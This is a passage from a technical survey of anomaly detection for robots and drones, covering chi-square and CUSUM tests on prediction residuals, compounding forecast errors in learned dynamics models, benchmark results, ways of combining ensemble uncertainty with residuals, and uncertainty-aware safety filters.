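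If the model is right and the noise is Gaussian, $e$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. Multiplying it by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ gives a vector $w$ whose $d$ components are independent and have variance 1. The score is then

$$S = e^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}e = w^{\mathsf T}w = w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2 .$$

A sum of $d$ squared independent standard Gaussian variables follows the chi-square distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $d$ and variance $2d$. To alert on a share $\alpha$ of normal steps, the engineer sets the threshold $h$ at the value that a chi-square variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. In two dimensions this probability is $e^{-h/2}$, so $h = -2\ln\alpha$, or 9.21 for a false-alert rate of 1%.

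Suppose a drone's forward and sideways position errors each have a variance of 4 cm² and a covariance of 3 cm², because gusts mostly blow along one diagonal. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 3\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{7}\begin{pmatrix}4 & -3\\ -3 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The residuals $(3, 3)$ cm and $(3, -3)$ cm have the same length, so a test on length alone would treat them the same. The first lies along the gusty diagonal and scores $18/7 \approx 2.6$, while the second scores 18. In normal operation, 28% of steps score at least 2.6, but only about one in 8,000 scores 18 or more, so only the second residual causes an alert.

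Engineers can also run the test without an independent record of the drone's position. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) contrasts it with a related statistic for the error in the estimated state. Engineers can compute that statistic only in simulation or with an external tracking system.

The chi-square threshold is reliable only to the extent that $\Sigma$ is accurate and the Gaussian assumption holds. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) describes a simulated system that tracks drones by their 5G radio signals. Its filter was overconfident, and no single sensor noise setting could correct this, because the filter ignored correlations between axes and some bearing errors were far larger than expected under a Gaussian distribution. The paper advises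 against using such a filter's uncertainty to decide which measurements to accept.

Even a perfect filter can go wrong if engineers retune it on the wrong data. Many tracking systems discard measurements that fail the test, and Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, proves that the remaining residuals are too small on average. Their covariance is $\gamma\Sigma$, with

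$$\gamma = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\left[S \mid S \le h\right] < 1 .$$

In two dimensions with a 5% false-alert rate, $\gamma$ is 0.84. If an engineer re-estimates $\Sigma$ from the accepted measurements and keeps the same threshold, the actual false-alert rate rises to 8%. Re-estimating a second time raises it to nearly 10%. Dividing the accepted scores by $\gamma$ restores the correct average.

A single-step test is also weak against small, persistent faults. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the scores over time:

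$$c_t = \max(0,\; c_{t-1} + S_t - b).$$

The monitor alerts when $c_t$ passes its own threshold, then resets it to zero. Murguia and Ruths prove that $b$ should be larger than $d$, the average score in normal operation, because otherwise the sum grows until it causes a false alert. With $d = 2$ and $b = 2.5$, a small sensor offset that raises the average score to 3.5 increases the sum by about 1 per step, even though only about 6% of the individual scores would pass 9.21.

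### Learned models and longer forecasts

Many machines have no accurate linear model, so engineers train a network to predict the next state. The residual is defined the same way, but engineers usually set the threshold from normal runs because the network does not provide a reliable $\Sigma$. They also have to choose how far ahead to predict.

A one-step model can forecast further ahead if it takes its own prediction as the next input. Errors then build up. Suppose the model's one-step error is at most $\varepsilon$ at the states the machine actually visits, and that two inputs a distance $r$ apart never lead to predictions more than $Lr$ apart. If the forecast is off by $E_n$ after $n$ steps, the next step stretches that error to at most $LE_n$ and adds at most $\varepsilon$:

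$$E_{n+1} \le L E_n + \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E_n \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}.$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rougher version of this bound, which it credits to Asadi and colleagues (2018). With $\varepsilon = 1$ cm and $L = 1.2$, the limit is 26 cm after ten steps and 187 cm after twenty. With $L = 0.8$, it never exceeds 5 cm, because each step shrinks the earlier error by at least 20% and adds at most 1 cm. These are worst cases, but they explain why a long forecast may be useless for a drone near a stall and adequate for a well-damped robot arm.

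*Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) observes that short forecasts avoid compounding errors but make a model much less useful for anticipating the future. Another option is to train a model to predict a distant state directly. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) found that such a model led to better action choices than a one-step model. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 44% performance gain from a model that generates whole sequences of states at once.

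However, the direct model was the worst of three in Or's PushT experiments. Its average error over 32 steps was 0.0226, in units of the training data's standard deviation, compared with 0.0100 for an ensemble of one-step models fed their own predictions. The pusher has a built-in controller that moves it toward each commanded position, which probably reduces errors from earlier steps. The direct model also had fewer training updates, so the comparison does not show which method is better in general. The best model, with an error of 0.0022, was a one-step model that received the last few commands and positions, since the pusher's speed cannot be determined from a single position.

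### A benchmark of changed dynamics

The most detailed early test of forecast residuals as a monitoring signal is the 2021 benchmark by Danesh and Fern. They trained controllers for seven simulated tasks: LunarLander, CartPole, Acrobot and four walking or running robots. For each task they recorded 10,000 normal runs. They then recorded 1,000 runs with each of eight anomalies, starting the anomaly at a random time and continuing it until the run ended. Four of the anomalies affected sensors: added noise, a reading stuck at zero, a wrong scale factor and slow drift. The other four affected the machine's motion: wind from either side, altered gravity, and changed lengths, masses or engine power.

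The main detector was an ensemble of five recurrent networks, which carry a memory of earlier observations. Each network drew eight samples of the future observation, and the score was the average distance between these 40 samples and the actual observation. Because the networks received past observations but not the actions, they learned how each machine moves under its usual controller. A change in the controller's behaviour would therefore raise the score even if the physics stayed the same.

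The detector gave these results with one-step forecasts. A CUSUM rule triggered the alerts, and the last two columns are for motion anomalies.

| Task | AUROC, sensor anomalies | AUROC, motion anomalies | Detection delay (steps) | False alerts (share of normal steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1.000 | 0.834 | 4.2 | 9% |
| CartPole | 0.979 | 0.839 | 3.6 | 16% |
| LunarLander | 1.000 | 0.819 | 6.7 | 8% |
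| Ant | 1.000 | 0.783 | 2.6 | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.995 | 0.829 | 2.7 | 10% |
| Hopper | 0.993 | 0.836 | 5.2 | 12% |
| Walker2D | 0.740 | 0.867 | 4.4 | 11% |

The method is mainly meant to check the physics, but changes in the physics were harder to detect than faulty sensors in every task except Walker2D. The short detection delays are also less impressive because the monitor raised false alerts on roughly one normal step in ten, which would be about five per second on a machine that takes 50 steps per second. Danesh and Fern consider this rate far too high for practical use.

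Short forecasts did slightly better on average. One-step forecasts had a higher AUROC than ten-step forecasts in all seven tasks, by margins from 0.009 in CartPole to 0.059 in Hopper. (The averages in the table do not quite match the paper's overall averages, so the smaller margins mean little.) Slow drift was the exception because it builds up over a longer forecast. If a position sensor drifts by 1 mm per step, a one-step forecast starts from the latest drifted reading, so its residual includes only the newest millimetre of drift. The residual of a forecast made 20 steps ago includes 20 mm. The longer forecast is better only if its own error is less than 20 times that of the one-step forecast. When a sensor sticks at zero, the change is complete after one step, and a longer forecast only spreads it over time.

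The model's design mattered more than the horizon. Using five networks instead of one raised the one-step AUROC by 0.028 to 0.075. Replacing the recurrent memory with a fixed window of recent observations lowered it from 0.890 to 0.783 in Acrobot and from 0.865 to 0.798 in Ant.

### Comparing a forecast with itself

A model that can forecast over different intervals allows a check that requires no new observation. Suppose it predicts that a drone will be at 12.0 metres in four seconds. The same model predicts the state in two seconds, and from there another two seconds ahead, and arrives at 11.1 metres. At least one of these forecasts is wrong. If $f_n$ is a forecast over $n$ steps, the gap is

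$$\bigl\lVert f_{m+n}(s,\, a_{0:m+n-1}) - f_n\bigl(f_m(s,\, a_{0:m-1}),\; a_{m:m+n-1}\bigr)\bigr\rVert ,$$

where $a_{0:m-1}$ stands for the first $m$ commands.

Shikhman (2026), in *Semigroup Consistency as a Diagnostic for Learned Physics Simulators*, tested the version without commands, dividing the gap by the size of the direct forecast. He trained two kinds of network on simulations of heat flow and of a simple model fluid. Over all the test runs, the gap had a rank correlation of 0.635 with the error of long forecasts, but that figure pools different systems and networks. Within a single type of network forecasting the fluid in familiar conditions, some of the correlations he reports are as low as 0.158 and 0.247. The check therefore seems better at identifying a poor model than at telling which of a good model's forecasts will fail. Training networks to reduce the gap did not reliably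 improve their long forecasts.

Forecasts can agree perfectly and still all be wrong, for example if the model has learned the wrong strength of gravity. A one-step model that forecasts by repeating its step passes the check automatically, because its direct and composed forecasts are the same calculation. The check also requires the state to contain everything that affects the future. If a drone's state omits the wind, even the best possible forecasts can disagree. Although Or defines the version with commands, he did not test it, because his direct model accepted only sequences of length 32.

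### Looking further ahead

Control engineers look for irrecoverable states, which are safe now but lead to an accident whatever the controller does next. In *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, Kang (2022) explains why with the example of a drone that is heading for a tree but passes every one-step check until it is too close to turn.

One method is to compute a reachable set, meaning all the states that the machine could occupy at a given time, allowing for uncertainty and disturbances. The monitor raises an alert if this set overlaps with an obstacle. Reachable sets grow quickly. If wind can accelerate the drone by up to 1 m/s² and nothing corrects for it, the position is uncertain by half a metre after one second and by 4.5 metres after three. Cautious sets therefore cause many needless alerts. Or describes a recent system, FORCE-OPT, that builds the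 sets from the outputs of trajectory predictors and adjusts them so that they contain the true outcome at a chosen rate. (A later section covers reachable sets that take model uncertainty into account.)

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, apply the same idea to unfamiliarity. Let $P(s,a)$ be a density model's estimate for a pair of state and action. A monitor could reject any action whose density is below some cutoff, but a common action may lead to a place where every further action is rare. The Lyapunov density model scores an action by the rarest pair that the machine will meet later, assuming that it chooses its future actions as well as possible:

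$$G(s_0,a_0) = \min_{a_1, a_2, \dots}\; \max_{t \ge 0}\; \bigl[-\log P(s_t, a_t)\bigr].$$

Suppose the cutoff is a density of 0.05, which corresponds to a score of 3.0. The first action has a density of 0.20, but every continuation passes through a state-action pair with a density of 0.001 or less. The second action has a density of 0.10 and can be followed by actions that keep the density at 0.08 or more. A one-step check accepts both actions and ranks the first higher, although it is riskier. The Lyapunov density model gives the first action a score of at least 6.9 and the second a score of 2.5, so only the second passes.

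Computing the minimum over all futures during a flight would take too long. Kang and colleagues instead train a network in advance by repeating the update

$$G(s,a) \leftarrow \max\Bigl\{-\log P(s,a),\; \min_{a'} G(s',a')\Bigr\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Each round carries the effect of rare states one step further back in time. The monitor then needs only one evaluation per action. Planning a fixed number of steps ahead with the ordinary density model does not achieve the same thing. For any such number, Kang and colleagues construct a case in which the planner reaches a state where every action is rare, even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics and the data.

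The experiments tested the Lyapunov density model as a constraint on a planner that used a learned dynamics model. The tasks were a hopping robot, LunarLander and simulated blood-sugar control. In all three, the Lyapunov density model gave a higher median reward than a one-step density limit, a limit on ensemble spread or no limit, when each method used its best cutoff. Results still depended heavily on the cutoff. With a loose cutoff, the hopper fell over. With a very strict one, it stood still, which kept it near its training data but failed the task. The experiments measured control rather than detection, and used falls and similar failures as a stand-in for leaving the training data.

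The guarantee assumes deterministic dynamics that stay the same after training. It ensures that a sequence of familiar actions exists, but the controller still has to choose them. Errors in the learned network weaken the guarantee, usually more for times further in the future. The guarantee does not cover a rotor that cracks in flight, because the crack changes the dynamics, so this check complements the residual but cannot replace it.

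### What a large residual can mean

A large residual can come from an abnormal transition, a poor prediction, or a sensor that failed while the machine moved as predicted.

Contact causes large residuals even in normal operation. When a robot's gripper closes near the edge of a cup, a difference of a millimetre can determine whether the cup stays put or tips over. A model that is accurate in free motion can be badly wrong for one or two steps around each touch. A single threshold for the whole task is therefore likely to be too low for contact or too high for everything else.

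How the error changes over time can help narrow down its cause. Spikes that also occur at the same stage of normal runs suggest contact or a weak model. A lasting error that grows with motor power suggests a change in the rotors. If one sensor disagrees with the model while the others fit it, that sensor may be faulty. These patterns are not proof, so Or recommends that a monitor record several scores, such as the raw residual, the ensemble spread and the size of recent changes in the commands, alongside the score that triggers the alert. He warns that even this record does not establish a physical cause, and his experiments did not test how well it would help an engineer find one.

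### Departures that leave the residual small

Each step of a drone's flight may be as predictable over the sea in calm air as over the city where it was trained, and flying at night doesn't make the steps less predictable. As the dynamics model generalises better, its residual becomes less useful for detecting unfamiliar places.

Some sensor faults disappear from the residual almost at once. Suppose a position sensor's reading jumps by two metres and stays offset by that amount. The first one-step residual is large. On the next step, the model starts from the shifted reading and predicts a shifted result. If the drone responds to its motors in the same way everywhere, this prediction matches the next reading, and the residual returns to normal while the drone is still two metres from its measured position. A monitor that alerts only after several high scores in a row would miss the fault.

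Delayed observations can be even harder to detect. If every reading arrives three steps late, a model that receives the commands can detect the mismatch, but mainly when the commands change. After a command to climb, the model predicts an immediate rise, but the readings still show a hover for three steps. During a steady hover, old and current readings are nearly the same, so the residual stays small until the delay makes the controller overcorrect and the drone starts to oscillate.

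### What a check needs before the action

A residual test run before an action is taken can't use the observed outcome, so it has to compare the prediction with something else. Some controllers output a planned sequence of states along with the actions, which can be used for this comparison. A separate dynamics model can predict the state that each action will produce, and the residual is the difference between the planned state and the predicted one.

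Or's PushT experiments imitated this arrangement with recorded runs. Each window contained 33 positions and 32 commands, covering 3.2 seconds. Five one-step networks predicted each next position from the current position and command, and the score was the largest gap in the window between their average prediction and the recorded position. The AUROC of 0.982 came from 700 normal windows and 5,250 edited ones. Every edit altered only the positions or only the commands, which creates the kind of mismatch this score measures. A real controller's bad plan may well contain wrong actions and wrong states that fit together, and the result does not show how often the check would detect such a plan.

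Many controllers output only actions, so the monitor has no planned states to compare against and needs its own predictor to estimate the states those actions would lead to. The monitor can still check whether the predicted states are familiar and physically possible. If a controller plans in an internal representation instead of physical states, a decoder must first translate the plan, and the decoder adds errors.

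The dynamics model also has to be independent enough of the controller for their agreement to be useful evidence. If both were trained on the same demonstrations, they may make the same wrong prediction, as members of an ensemble can.

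## Combining uncertainty with the dynamics check

An ensemble of dynamics models gives a monitor the residual of the average prediction for the dynamics check and the spread of the members' predictions as an estimate of uncertainty. The monitor must combine these two numbers into one decision, and some common rules for doing so discard the information that the spread adds.

### Dividing the residual by the spread

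One rule scales the residual by the spread, so that an error counts for more where the models agree. For a single state variable with observed or proposed value $x$, ensemble mean $\mu$ and ensemble standard deviation $\sigma$, the spread-scaled residual is

$$q = \frac{|x-\mu|}{\sigma+\lambda}.$$

The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the score from becoming very large when the members agree almost exactly. Without it, a negligible error of 0.01 would score 10 wherever the spread was 0.001. With $\lambda$ set to 0.03, in units of the training data's standard deviation, the same error scores 0.32.

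Suppose the observed value is 1.30 and $\lambda$ is 0.03.

| Five predictions | $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | Residual | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 1.00, 1.02, 0.99, 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.016 | 0.30 | 6.5 |
| 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.6 | 1.00 | 0.447 | 0.30 | 0.63 |

The average prediction is off by 0.30 in both rows, but the second score is about a tenth of the first. The lower score is right in one sense, because when the members' predictions range from 0.4 to 1.6, an outcome of 1.30 is no evidence that the physics has changed. But the members' disagreement is a sign that the input is unfamiliar, and a monitor that uses only $q$ would treat the second row as more normal than the first. The monitor should therefore track the spread separately, with its own threshold or at least its own log entry.

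A larger $\lambda$ weakens the masking. With $\lambda = 1$, the two scores would be 0.30 and 0.21, and $q$ would be roughly the plain residual multiplied by a constant.

The spread also does not include ordinary noise. For the drone in familiar gusts, the five models agreed closely on the average climb speed, but gusts typically moved the true speed about 0.7 m/s to either side. With $\lambda = 0.03$ m/s, a routine deviation of that size scores 3.7, while an error of 1.5 m/s on the iced rotors, where the models disagreed, scores only 1.8. The rule works better for the cracked rotor blade, where the models agreed and an error of 1.5 m/s scores 8.

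The preprint *Model-free Anomaly Detection for Dynamical Systems with Gaussian Processes* (2026) models the dynamics with a Gaussian process and combines the model's uncertainty with the effects of process and sensor noise to get the distribution that the residual should have in normal operation. The score is a p-value, the probability that a normal transition would produce a residual at least this large. If the noise estimate is right, gusts stop causing excess alerts. High model uncertainty still masks large residuals, because it widens the distribution.

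### What the two readings suggest

| | Small residual | Large residual |
|---|---|---|
| **Low spread** | Familiar input and the expected motion. Faults that leave the motion predictable, such as a constant sensor offset, also end up here. | Changed dynamics, a sensor fault or an error common to all the models. Ordinary noise and contact can look the same for a step or two. |
| **High spread** | Unfamiliar input, but the average prediction was about right, perhaps by luck. | Unfamiliar input and a wrong prediction. The model is too unreliable here to show whether the physics has changed. |

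The spread-scaled residual works well for the top row. It does not distinguish between the two cells in the bottom row, and it may give both of them scores similar to those for normal operation.

If a monitor has no planned states to check, it can use only the spread before an action, so it can distinguish the rows of the table but not the columns.

### Rules for two separate signals

Let $u$ be the spread and $r$ the plain residual, with thresholds $h_u$ and $h_r$. A monitor can alert if either signal reaches its threshold,

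$$u \ge h_u \quad\text{or}\quad r \ge h_r,$$

or only if both do. The first rule catches the iced rotors through $u$ and the cracked blade through $r$. The second misses both cases if only one signal is high in each. It makes sense when an alert has expensive consequences, such as an emergency landing. At fixed thresholds, the "either" rule can only add false alerts compared with one signal alone, and the "both" rule can only remove them.

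A graded version of the "either" rule divides each signal by a reference value and takes the larger ratio:

$$S = \max\left(\frac{u}{c_u},\; \frac{r}{c_r}\right).$$

If the reference values are the thresholds themselves, $S \ge 1$ is the same as the "either" rule, and replacing the maximum with the minimum gives the "both" rule. But engineers often choose the reference values from typical normal data and then set a single threshold on $S$, which fixes the balance between the signals without testing it.

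A weighted sum,

$$S = w_u\,\frac{u}{c_u} + w_r\,\frac{r}{c_r},$$

can detect weak evidence in both signals at once. If each stands at 80% of its own threshold, neither of the first two rules causes an alert, but an equally weighted sum of 1.6 may pass a cutoff of 1.5. The cost is that a very low value of one signal partly cancels a high value of the other, and someone has to choose the weights.

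Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty*, found that a weighted sum helped in image classification. For each image, they combined measures of its distance from the training data with measures of how undecided the classifier was. With thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images, the combination caught more OOD images than each of three established detectors in 21 of 22 pairings of a network with a test set. With one network trained on small photographs, for example, it caught 83.2% of images of house numbers, compared with 72.9% for the best single detector.

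Kaur and colleagues fitted the weights by logistic regression on a small sample of OOD images. People building a drone monitor rarely have OOD data. Kaur and colleagues report similar results when they replaced the OOD sample with normal images altered to mislead the network, but there is no obvious way to create a similar substitute for data from a drone with a cracked rotor.

Weights can also fail to carry over to new conditions. In the preprint *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested a fixed score that combines ensemble disagreement with a measure of closeness to the training data. On held-out cases, adding the closeness measure worsened the ranking of prediction errors in both directions of transfer, while ensemble disagreement alone remained informative. Mittag and colleagues also found no discernible gain from a score that gave equal weight to transitions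 and to the rarity of state-action pairs.

Combining two checks can also save computing time. A monitor can run a fast check at every step and a slow one only when the fast check's score is high. If the checks take times $k_1$ and $k_2$ and the fast check passes a share $p$ of steps to the slow one, the average time per step is $k_1 + p\,k_2$. Mittag and colleagues timed their own detector at 1.7 microseconds per transition and a probabilistic ensemble at 222. If 5% of steps went on to the ensemble, the average would be about 13 microseconds. However, if the slow check has to confirm the fast one, this is the "both" rule again, and the monitor misses any anomaly that the fast check misses. The saving is also irrelevant on a machine that takes 50 steps per second, which leaves 20,000 microseconds for each. It matters more when the second check runs a large image model or predicts many steps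 ahead.

A system can also respond differently to different kinds of uncertainty instead of raising a single alert. *TRIAGE* (2026), a preprint on robot manipulation, cleans up the observation when there are signs of sensor noise and dampens the policy's actions when there are signs of changed dynamics. Its "epistemic" signal for changed dynamics compares the ensemble's mean prediction with the observed state, so it is a residual in the sense used here. During calibration, the method also drops any state variable that the ensemble predicts poorly even in normal runs, so that these errors do not inflate the signal.

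### Scoring against sampled outcomes

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built uncertainty into the residual itself. Their detector, PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), is a bootstrap ensemble of five networks that each predict a mean and a variance for every variable of the next state. PEDM draws 200 samples from each network, which gives 1,000 possible next states, and compares them with the state that follows. If $\tilde s^{(k,j)}$ is sample $j$ from network $k$ and the state has $d$ variables, the score is the smallest mean squared error:

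$$S_t = \min_{k,j}\; \frac{1}{d}\,\bigl\lVert \tilde s^{(k,j)} - s_{t+1} \bigr\rVert^2 .$$

A transition counts as normal if at least one sample is close to it. Haider and colleagues also tried the maximum, median and mean error, but the minimum did best in all their scenarios. The minimum suits actions with several possible results. If a gripper may leave a cup standing or tip it over, the average prediction matches neither outcome, but a wide distribution contains samples near both.

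The minimum hides errors in the same way $q$ does. If we treat the five predictions in the first table as samples, the one closest to 1.30 is off by 0.28 in the first row and by only 0.10 in the second.

The main experiments used four simulated machines: CartPole, the running robot HalfCheetah, and two robot arms, one that pushes an object (Pusher) and one that reaches for a target (Reacher). At a random time in each episode, Haider and colleagues changed the machine's mass, altered its actions in one of three ways, or applied a steady outside force. They ran 100 episodes per disturbance. The table gives average AUROC values.

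| | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM, severe disturbances | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Best other detector, severe disturbances | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Variance of the samples alone, severe disturbances | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| PEDM, minor disturbances | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The minor disturbances changed most quantities by 1% and barely affected the controllers' reward, so Haider and colleagues consider it acceptable to miss them.

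CartPole shows most clearly what the dynamics model adds. The controller corrected for even severe disturbances, lost only 2% of its reward and stayed in states that it often visited in training. Detectors that look for rare states therefore had few unusual states to detect, while PEDM could detect that actions no longer had their usual effects. Giving a nearest-neighbour detector the actions as well as the states raised its AUROC on CartPole from 0.49 to 0.65. Some detectors also mistook normal behaviour for an anomaly. Each CartPole run begins with a short movement into a stable position, which makes up little of the training data, so density-based detectors gave it higher scores than the disturbances that came later.

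The samples' variance was a much weaker signal than the prediction error in every task. Haider and colleagues suspect that the networks often made similar, confident and wrong predictions in disturbed states, as in the cracked-rotor case. But the variance mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so this result is not a clean test of ensemble disagreement.

The results provide less evidence on whether uncertainty improves on a plain residual. In one HalfCheetah scenario, Haider and colleagues compared single networks with ensembles, and ordinary networks with probabilistic ones, and concluded that an ensemble of probabilistic networks was the best choice. But averaging several networks usually improves predictions, so some of the gain may come from accuracy. Their comparison of scoring methods omits the distance to the ensemble's mean, which would have separated the two effects. It does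 include the probability density of the observed state under the predicted distribution, which scored 0.95 on CartPole, close to PEDM, and 0.84 on HalfCheetah, well below PEDM. HalfCheetah's state has 23 variables, and in that many dimensions tiny prediction errors can make a normal state look extremely improbable.

PEDM had no clear advantage over Danesh and Fern's recurrent detector on the sensor faults in their benchmark. Its average AUROC was higher than the detector's published figure in three tasks and lower in four. It did worst on slow drift, with an AUROC of 0.57 in CartPole. Haider and colleagues could not reproduce the published figures, so this comparison is uncertain.

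### The PushT comparison

Or's PushT study compares a plain residual with combined scores computed from the same five networks. It uses the recorded windows described earlier, some of which he edited so that positions and commands no longer matched.

The test used six kinds of edit. Four changed the positions by adding a brief smooth bump, replacing the later part of the path with a delayed copy, speeding up a stretch, or rotating a series of movements. The other two changed six successive commands, either by reversing and enlarging them or by shifting them in a random direction. Each edit was applied at five strengths to 175 windows, and the resulting 5,250 edited windows were compared with 700 normal ones.

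| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain residual | 0.982 |
| Spread-scaled residual | 0.972 |
| Maximum of three channels | 0.957 |
| Ensemble spread alone | 0.828 |
| Changes in position alone | 0.592 |

The combined score was the maximum of three channels: the spread-scaled residual, the changes in position and the changes in command, each divided by a reference value from normal data. It performed better than the weakest channel but worse than the spread-scaled residual alone.

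Taking a maximum never lowers a window's score, but it can lower AUROC, because AUROC depends on the order of the scores and an extra channel can raise normal windows more than edited ones. Suppose a normal window containing a quick but legitimate change of direction has a residual score of 0.3 and a movement score of 0.9, while an edited window has a residual score of 0.7 and a movement score of 0.4. The residual correctly ranks the edited window higher, but the maximum reverses the order by giving 0.9 to the normal window and 0.7 to the edited one. Dividing each channel by a reference value puts the channels on a common scale but does not make them equally good at separating the two classes. Because Or did not keep the scores of individual windows, he could not determine which channel caused the drop.

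Dividing by the spread also lowered the AUROC slightly, probably because an edit produces an unusual pairing of position and command, on which the networks disagree more. An edit would then raise both the numerator and the denominator of $q$, which would cancel part of the signal. The spread's own AUROC of 0.828 fits this explanation.

The test favours residuals by design, because every edit creates the kind of mismatch they measure. The spread could well be the better signal when a controller in an unfamiliar place makes a consistent but poor plan, but PushT contains no such cases.

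The differences at the top of the table are also small. The first two scores are only 0.010 apart, and that gap might not hold if the experiment were repeated, because the results come from one split of the data and one set of trained networks, the windows overlap, and Or gives no confidence intervals. Average precision, another measure of ranking quality that he reports, is high for every score, but 88.2% of the windows were edited, so a random ranking would already reach about 0.88. Changes in position alone reach 0.901. The pooled figures also don't show how results differed between edits. At one fixed threshold on the implementation's composite score, weak bumps, accelerations and rotations caused noticeably fewer alerts than edits to the commands.

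Or advises comparing scores on the task the monitor has to perform, using one to trigger the alert, and logging the others. The best score in a comparison also needs a fresh test, because choosing it from several makes its result look better than it is. The advice to log the spread without acting on it carries a risk that could not show up in PushT. If the spread is the only warning of an unfamiliar situation, the drone will keep flying and no alert will be raised.

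### Treating uncertain futures as failures

The rules so far judge a single transition or a short plan. A look-ahead check depends even more on uncertainty estimates, because it relies on long chains of predictions, and the chains that most need checking may pass through states that are not in the model's training data.

One remedy is to stop a forecast where the model becomes unreliable. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a preprint, describes a method that restricts simulated futures to state-action pairs where the epistemic uncertainty of the next state stays below a limit. This keeps bad predictions out of the calculation, but on its own it doesn't discourage the controller from entering the uncertain region.

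Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, count a predicted future as a failure when the prediction is uncertain. Their system uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers $z$, the latent state, and predicts how $z$ changes after each action. A classifier trained on labeled failures gives a safety margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative after a failure, such as a block falling over. A safety filter can then predict an action's outcome and override the action if it would make failure unavoidable.

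Such a filter is reliable only if its forecasts are accurate. In one example, a world model had never been trained on a car entering a certain forbidden region. When the model forecast an action that led into that region, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere, so the filter would have approved the action. Checking only the predicted latent state cannot reveal this error, because the false forecast resembles ordinary training data.

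Seo and colleagues therefore trained five or ten additional small networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Each returns a Gaussian distribution $\hat f_k$. The disagreement $u$ is the entropy of the mixture of all $K$ distributions minus their average entropy:

$$u = H\!\left(\frac1K\sum_{k}\hat f_k\right) - \frac1K\sum_{k}H(\hat f_k).$$

Like the variance decomposition described earlier, this removes the noise that every network predicts and leaves the disagreement between them. Seo and colleagues chose a version of entropy with an exact formula for mixtures of Gaussians, so it needs no sampling. They kept the ensemble separate from the world model because training several full world models would take a lot of computation and, in their experience, be less reliable. The world model and ensemble together take less than 0.1 seconds per prediction on a desktop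 computer.

The next step is a threshold $\varepsilon$ for the disagreement. In the two simulated tasks, Seo and colleagues calibrated it on held-out runs so that, with probability at least 95%, a new run of the same kind would have at most 5% of its steps above the threshold. (The next section explains such guarantees.)

They then combined the known failures with the uncertain predictions in one margin,

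$$m(z,u) = \min\bigl\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\varepsilon-u)\bigr\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the classifier predicts a failure or if the disagreement exceeds $\varepsilon$, so this is the "either" rule again, applied to imagined steps as well as to the present one. Reachability analysis extends it into the future:

$$V(z_t,u_t) = \min\Bigl\{m(z_t,u_t),\; \max_{a} V(z_{t+1},u_{t+1})\Bigr\}.$$

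$V$ is the worst margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible. A negative $V$ means every available sequence of actions leads to a failure or to a state where the model's predictions are unreliable. Seo and colleagues approximate $V$ by reinforcement learning on imagined futures, which also produces a fallback policy trained to keep $V$ high. The Lyapunov density model uses the same recursion as $V$ with the signs reversed.

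Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 1$. On the first of two paths, the classifier's margin never drops below 0.6, but the disagreement reaches 0.9 at the third step. On the second, the margin drops to 0.3 and the disagreement never exceeds 0.2. A filter that uses only the classifier ranks the first path higher because its lowest margin is larger. The combined margin is $-0.4$ for the first path and 0.3 for the second, so a filter that uses it rejects the first.

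During operation, the filter checks the action the policy proposes. The fallback policy takes over if the disagreement for that action exceeds $\varepsilon$ or if the predicted safety value is near or below zero. In an extension, the robot stops when the filter rejects the proposed action and the fallback's action is also too uncertain.

Seo and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car with constant speed and three steering commands, for which they could calculate which states were truly safe. When the training data contained no failures, the filter classified states as safe or unsafe with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on safe and on unsafe states) of 0.94. Replacing the disagreement with the variance of the ensemble's mean predictions gave 0.93. A density model of states and actions gave 0.92, and a density model of the latent state alone gave 0.77. Raising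 the filter's threshold $\varepsilon$ by 0.3 cut its balanced accuracy from 0.94 to 0.71.

A second car experiment gives direct evidence on whether combining the two signals works better than using one. The car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the training data consisted of 1,000 safe runs plus a varying number of random runs, some of which hit the obstacle. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Random runs added | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
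|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known failures only | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Known failures and uncertainty | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Using uncertainty helped a lot when there were few examples of failure, but did not help when there were many. With 50 random runs, it raised the share of safe outcomes from 63% to 82% across 181 difficult starts, where the car pointed at the obstacle. Across all of the roughly 10,000 possible starting states, it made almost no difference (98% without it and 97% with it).

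In the next, harder task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one, using only camera images and its own position readings. Each filter supervised the same policy in 1,000 attempts.

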